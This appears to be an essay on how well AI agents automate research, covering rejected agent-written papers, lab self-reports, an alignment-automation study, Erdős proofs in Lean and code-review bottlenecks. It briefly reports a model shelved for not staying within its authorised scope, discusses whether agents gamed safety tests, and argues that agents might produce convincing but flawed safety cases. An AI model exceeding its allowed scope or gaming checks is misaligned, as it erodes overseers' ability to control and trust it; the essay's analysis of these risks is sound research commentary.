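The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable drafts. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 colleagues predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors.

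The original authors rejected both papers:

| | Personas paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The tests were badly designed. The personas agent chose five traits by hand, such as cheerful and technical, and its results did not extend to a larger set of ten. It trained the model on text full of words typical of a trait, then tested for that trait mainly by counting such words from a list, so a model could score well on caution by writing "perhaps" more often.

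The other agent tested its alarm mostly on data that it had altered artificially. Given two batches of data, only one of which had made a model less accurate, the alarm identified that batch 76 per cent of the time when the changes were artificial but only 60 per cent when they were real, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

This agent also drew a conclusion that its evidence could not support. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not beat simpler methods, and inferred that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap".

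Both agents committed to a direction early. The personas agent set aside 42 hours for exploring approaches and settled on one after 5. The alarm agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper about why they had failed. Each agent started with its most ambitious idea and abandoned it after a small test that could easily have missed a real effect, so it ended up with one of its least interesting ideas.

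Each agent could send its drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

Unlike in the KataGo and Cruise car failures, where nothing in the system flagged the mistake in time, the agents here had correct criticism but did not act on the important parts. Kirgis and colleagues think one reason is that the reviews listed fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Working out which of twenty objections is fatal to a paper is a good example of deciding what matters. This case doesn't show that the AI reviewers had this ability and the agents lacked it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would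 have looked just as accurate.

### Would more compute have helped?

More reasoning helped. In trial runs without the extra reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote papers so poor that Kirgis and colleagues did not send them to the experts. But in the main runs both agents left more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent, so a larger one would probably have made little difference.

A second test, on the alarm question, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own harness. This agent had the opposite problem with money and spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It found a dataset that contained real changes, a clear improvement, but its experiments were still too small and it contributed nothing new.

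Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own ways of answering the questions. Some of the researchers who ran the study disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. I would worry more about these biases if the verdicts had been close. But the reviewers named specific faults, and both papers also broke the conference's page limit, so the conference would have rejected them unread.

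The agents did better at coming up with ideas. Both reviewers found the early hypotheses similar to their own starting hypotheses. The tests also predate GPT-6 Astra. Kirgis and colleagues could not use Anthropic's strongest model at the time because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research.

### Ideas that looked better than they were

An idea that an expert finds promising may still fail when somebody tries it. Chenglei Si and colleagues found that experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In a follow-up study, they recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas from both sources and had reviewers score the results. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) reports that the scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure.

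*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average changes, in points on a ten-point scale:

| Measure | Change for the model's ideas | Change for people's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The model's ideas scored higher on effectiveness beforehand, by 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards they scored lower, by 4.13 to 4.78, but this difference was small enough to be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't show that the people's ideas were better, though it does show fairly clearly that the model's apparent lead was illusory.

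Part of the drop may come from how the model's ideas were selected. The system generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ran a tournament to pick the most promising. Choosing the top-rated few from thousands of candidates tends to select some that are overrated. Suppose 100 ideas are all worth 5, but a first impression can be two points too high or too low. The top-ranked ideas will be rated 7 at first and 5 on closer inspection. A person who contributes one idea is less prone to this error, although she has presumably also chosen her favourite. The system's ideas also date from 2024, so newer models may do better.

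The human experts were also partly at fault, because they had read the proposals and overrated them. A reviewer can only guess whether a method will work until the experiment has been run. This makes it hard to train a model to have better ideas, because the ratings that are easy to collect reward ideas that sound good, and carrying out every idea would take months.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews of papers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty. An agent that relied on such reviews to judge its work could easily produce papers like the two that Kirgis and colleagues received, which discussed their limitations carefully but reported little that was new.

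### What the laboratories report

The companies' own figures are more encouraging. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every workday of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

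The agents still needed a lot of help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. That figure excludes failed tasks, so it does not show how often agents failed even with help. An AI system classified the tasks and left out those whose outcome it could not determine.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six kinds of work, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal share. This is limited evidence that people make the decisions, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the code for the next one may take thousands of lines. Even if agents made every decision, planning would be a small part of what they wrote. OpenAI says separately that people still set its priorities and judge which results to pursue.

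Counting sessions instead of words avoids this problem. *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarises an Anthropic study of 207,000 sessions in which scientists used Claude. Researchers spend about 7 per cent of their time developing ideas and hypotheses, but only 4.2 per cent of the sessions with Claude and 2.1 per cent of those with its coding tool were for this. Data analysis takes up 28 per cent of researchers' time, but made up 34 per cent of the sessions with Claude and 48 per cent of those with the coding tool. Scientists may use Claude less for developing ideas because they enjoy doing it themselves.

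Anthropic rates AI's role in its own research on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it identifies the problem itself and works with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. None of the work was at AL5.

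Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as office messages and used its own models to rate the work. The result may be roughly right, but outsiders cannot check it, and both companies benefit from appearing to be ahead. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that evidence on automating AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. The 26 per cent is also only a share of the work, and a laboratory could automate a quarter of its work while people still made all the decisions that determine whether the rest succeeds.

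METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has done the only outside check so far, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff between August and October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and did not think faster growth in compute could explain it.

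If METR is right, better methods can speed up progress even when compute is not growing any faster. That doesn't show whether automated research could sustain progress on fixed hardware. METR's measure covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the models' general improvement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful before publication. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts by saying that the details could help others go faster, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He also said METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

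### Does a clear score make the difference?

In August 2026, the same month as the two rejections, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme published a much more successful result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in a language model, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and giving in to prompts designed to get round the model's restrictions. The agents proposed training methods and data to improve the model's scores on several public safety tests without making it much less capable overall.

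The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results make it unlikely that the agents had merely gamed the original tests.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to attempt the same problems, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help.

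The clear score probably explains much of this success. If an agent tries two sets of training data, and one cuts deceptive answers from 30 to 20 per cent while the other cuts them to 25, it can develop the first further. The people had to propose a method in one shot, so they could not learn from the scores. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of repeated trial and error more than the quality of the initial ideas.

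A reviewer's verdict is much less useful to an agent than a score from a program. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested received fifteen rejections in a row, from which they could barely tell whether the latest draft was closer to acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues list several other projects in which agents beat human experts when a program could score each attempt, such as speeding up the training of a small language model.

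Still, nobody has varied the clarity of the score while keeping everything else the same. The alignment agents and the paper-writing agents worked on different problems, and perhaps the alignment problems were easier. A fairer test would give the alignment agents the same ten failures but withhold the safety tests, so that they had to decide how to recognise deception. If they still did about as well, the clarity of the score would not explain why they did better than the paper-writing agents.

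In the alignment study, people had already done that part of the work when they wrote the public tests, as the word "well-characterized" in the title reflects. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research have no such test and are hard for people to supervise. Even without trying to deceive anyone, agents could then produce a convincing case that a new model is safe, with mistakes that neither they nor the people checking them would notice. I find the argument persuasive in outline. The study by Si and colleagues, in which experts overrated the ideas, is a small example of the same problem.

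### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics lets us separate the difficulty of a problem from the difficulty of judging the answer. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and about half of those on the main public list remain unsolved. Epoch AI asked Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, to pick the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the resulting set of 68 problems, all unsolved in August 2026.

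Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 problems, while two earlier OpenAI models and two Anthropic models solved none. Each problem is a statement that the model has to prove or disprove in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

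Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Astra solved three more problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the last three problems cost more than the $300 allowed in the official test, so the extra compute mattered. But the returns were poor, as all the attempts cost over $220,000, about 11 times as much as the official run, for two and a half times as many solutions. That is about $44,000 for each problem solved, although no successful attempt cost more than $1,400. Most of the money went on problems Astra never solved, and nobody knew in advance which those would be.

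The scores understate what the model can do in ordinary mathematics, because writing a proof in Lean can be a large project. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite.

The count has also risen quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. That release does not replace Astra's score, since the fixed budget no longer applied. Companies have generally disclosed little about their compute use or failed attempts, so we cannot say how much of the jump from 5 to 17 came from a better model.

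These are real discoveries about unfamiliar problems, and Bloom chose only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The fact that a computer can check the proofs doesn't make the discoveries mere calculation, since a computer can check a human mathematician's proofs too. But Erdős had asked the questions, Bloom had decided which were worth answering, and Lean checked whether the answers were right. Astra's only part was solving the problems, which no one else had managed to do.

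### More code for people to check

Agents have changed daily work most in programming. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of code its research teams produce is easy to count, but that nobody is sure how it relates to progress in research.

He and colleagues looked inside one company that had told its developers to double their output. They counted pull requests, which are batches of changes that a developer submits for approval. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports what happened as AI came to write about 90 per cent of them:

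| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to final approval than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The company kept up by letting AI review more of the changes and approving some automatically, rather than by having people review faster.

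Anthropic has run into the same limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the constraint there too, and that the company compared this to Amdahl's law, a rule about computers that applies just as well to offices. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

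Suppose writing code takes 60 per cent of the time on a project, and agents do that part ten times as fast. The project then takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time, so it is about 2.2 times as fast. If agents could write the code instantly, the project would still be only 2.5 times as fast, because deciding what to build and checking the result would take as long as before.

Faster hardware would therefore bring smaller and smaller gains to such a project unless machines also took over the checking. The company that He and colleagues studied has begun to let machines do this. That may work well for routine changes, where automatic tests catch most mistakes. It is riskier when the reviewer's main job is to ask whether the change should be made at all.

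Reducing human review also requires agents that keep to their assigned tasks. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.
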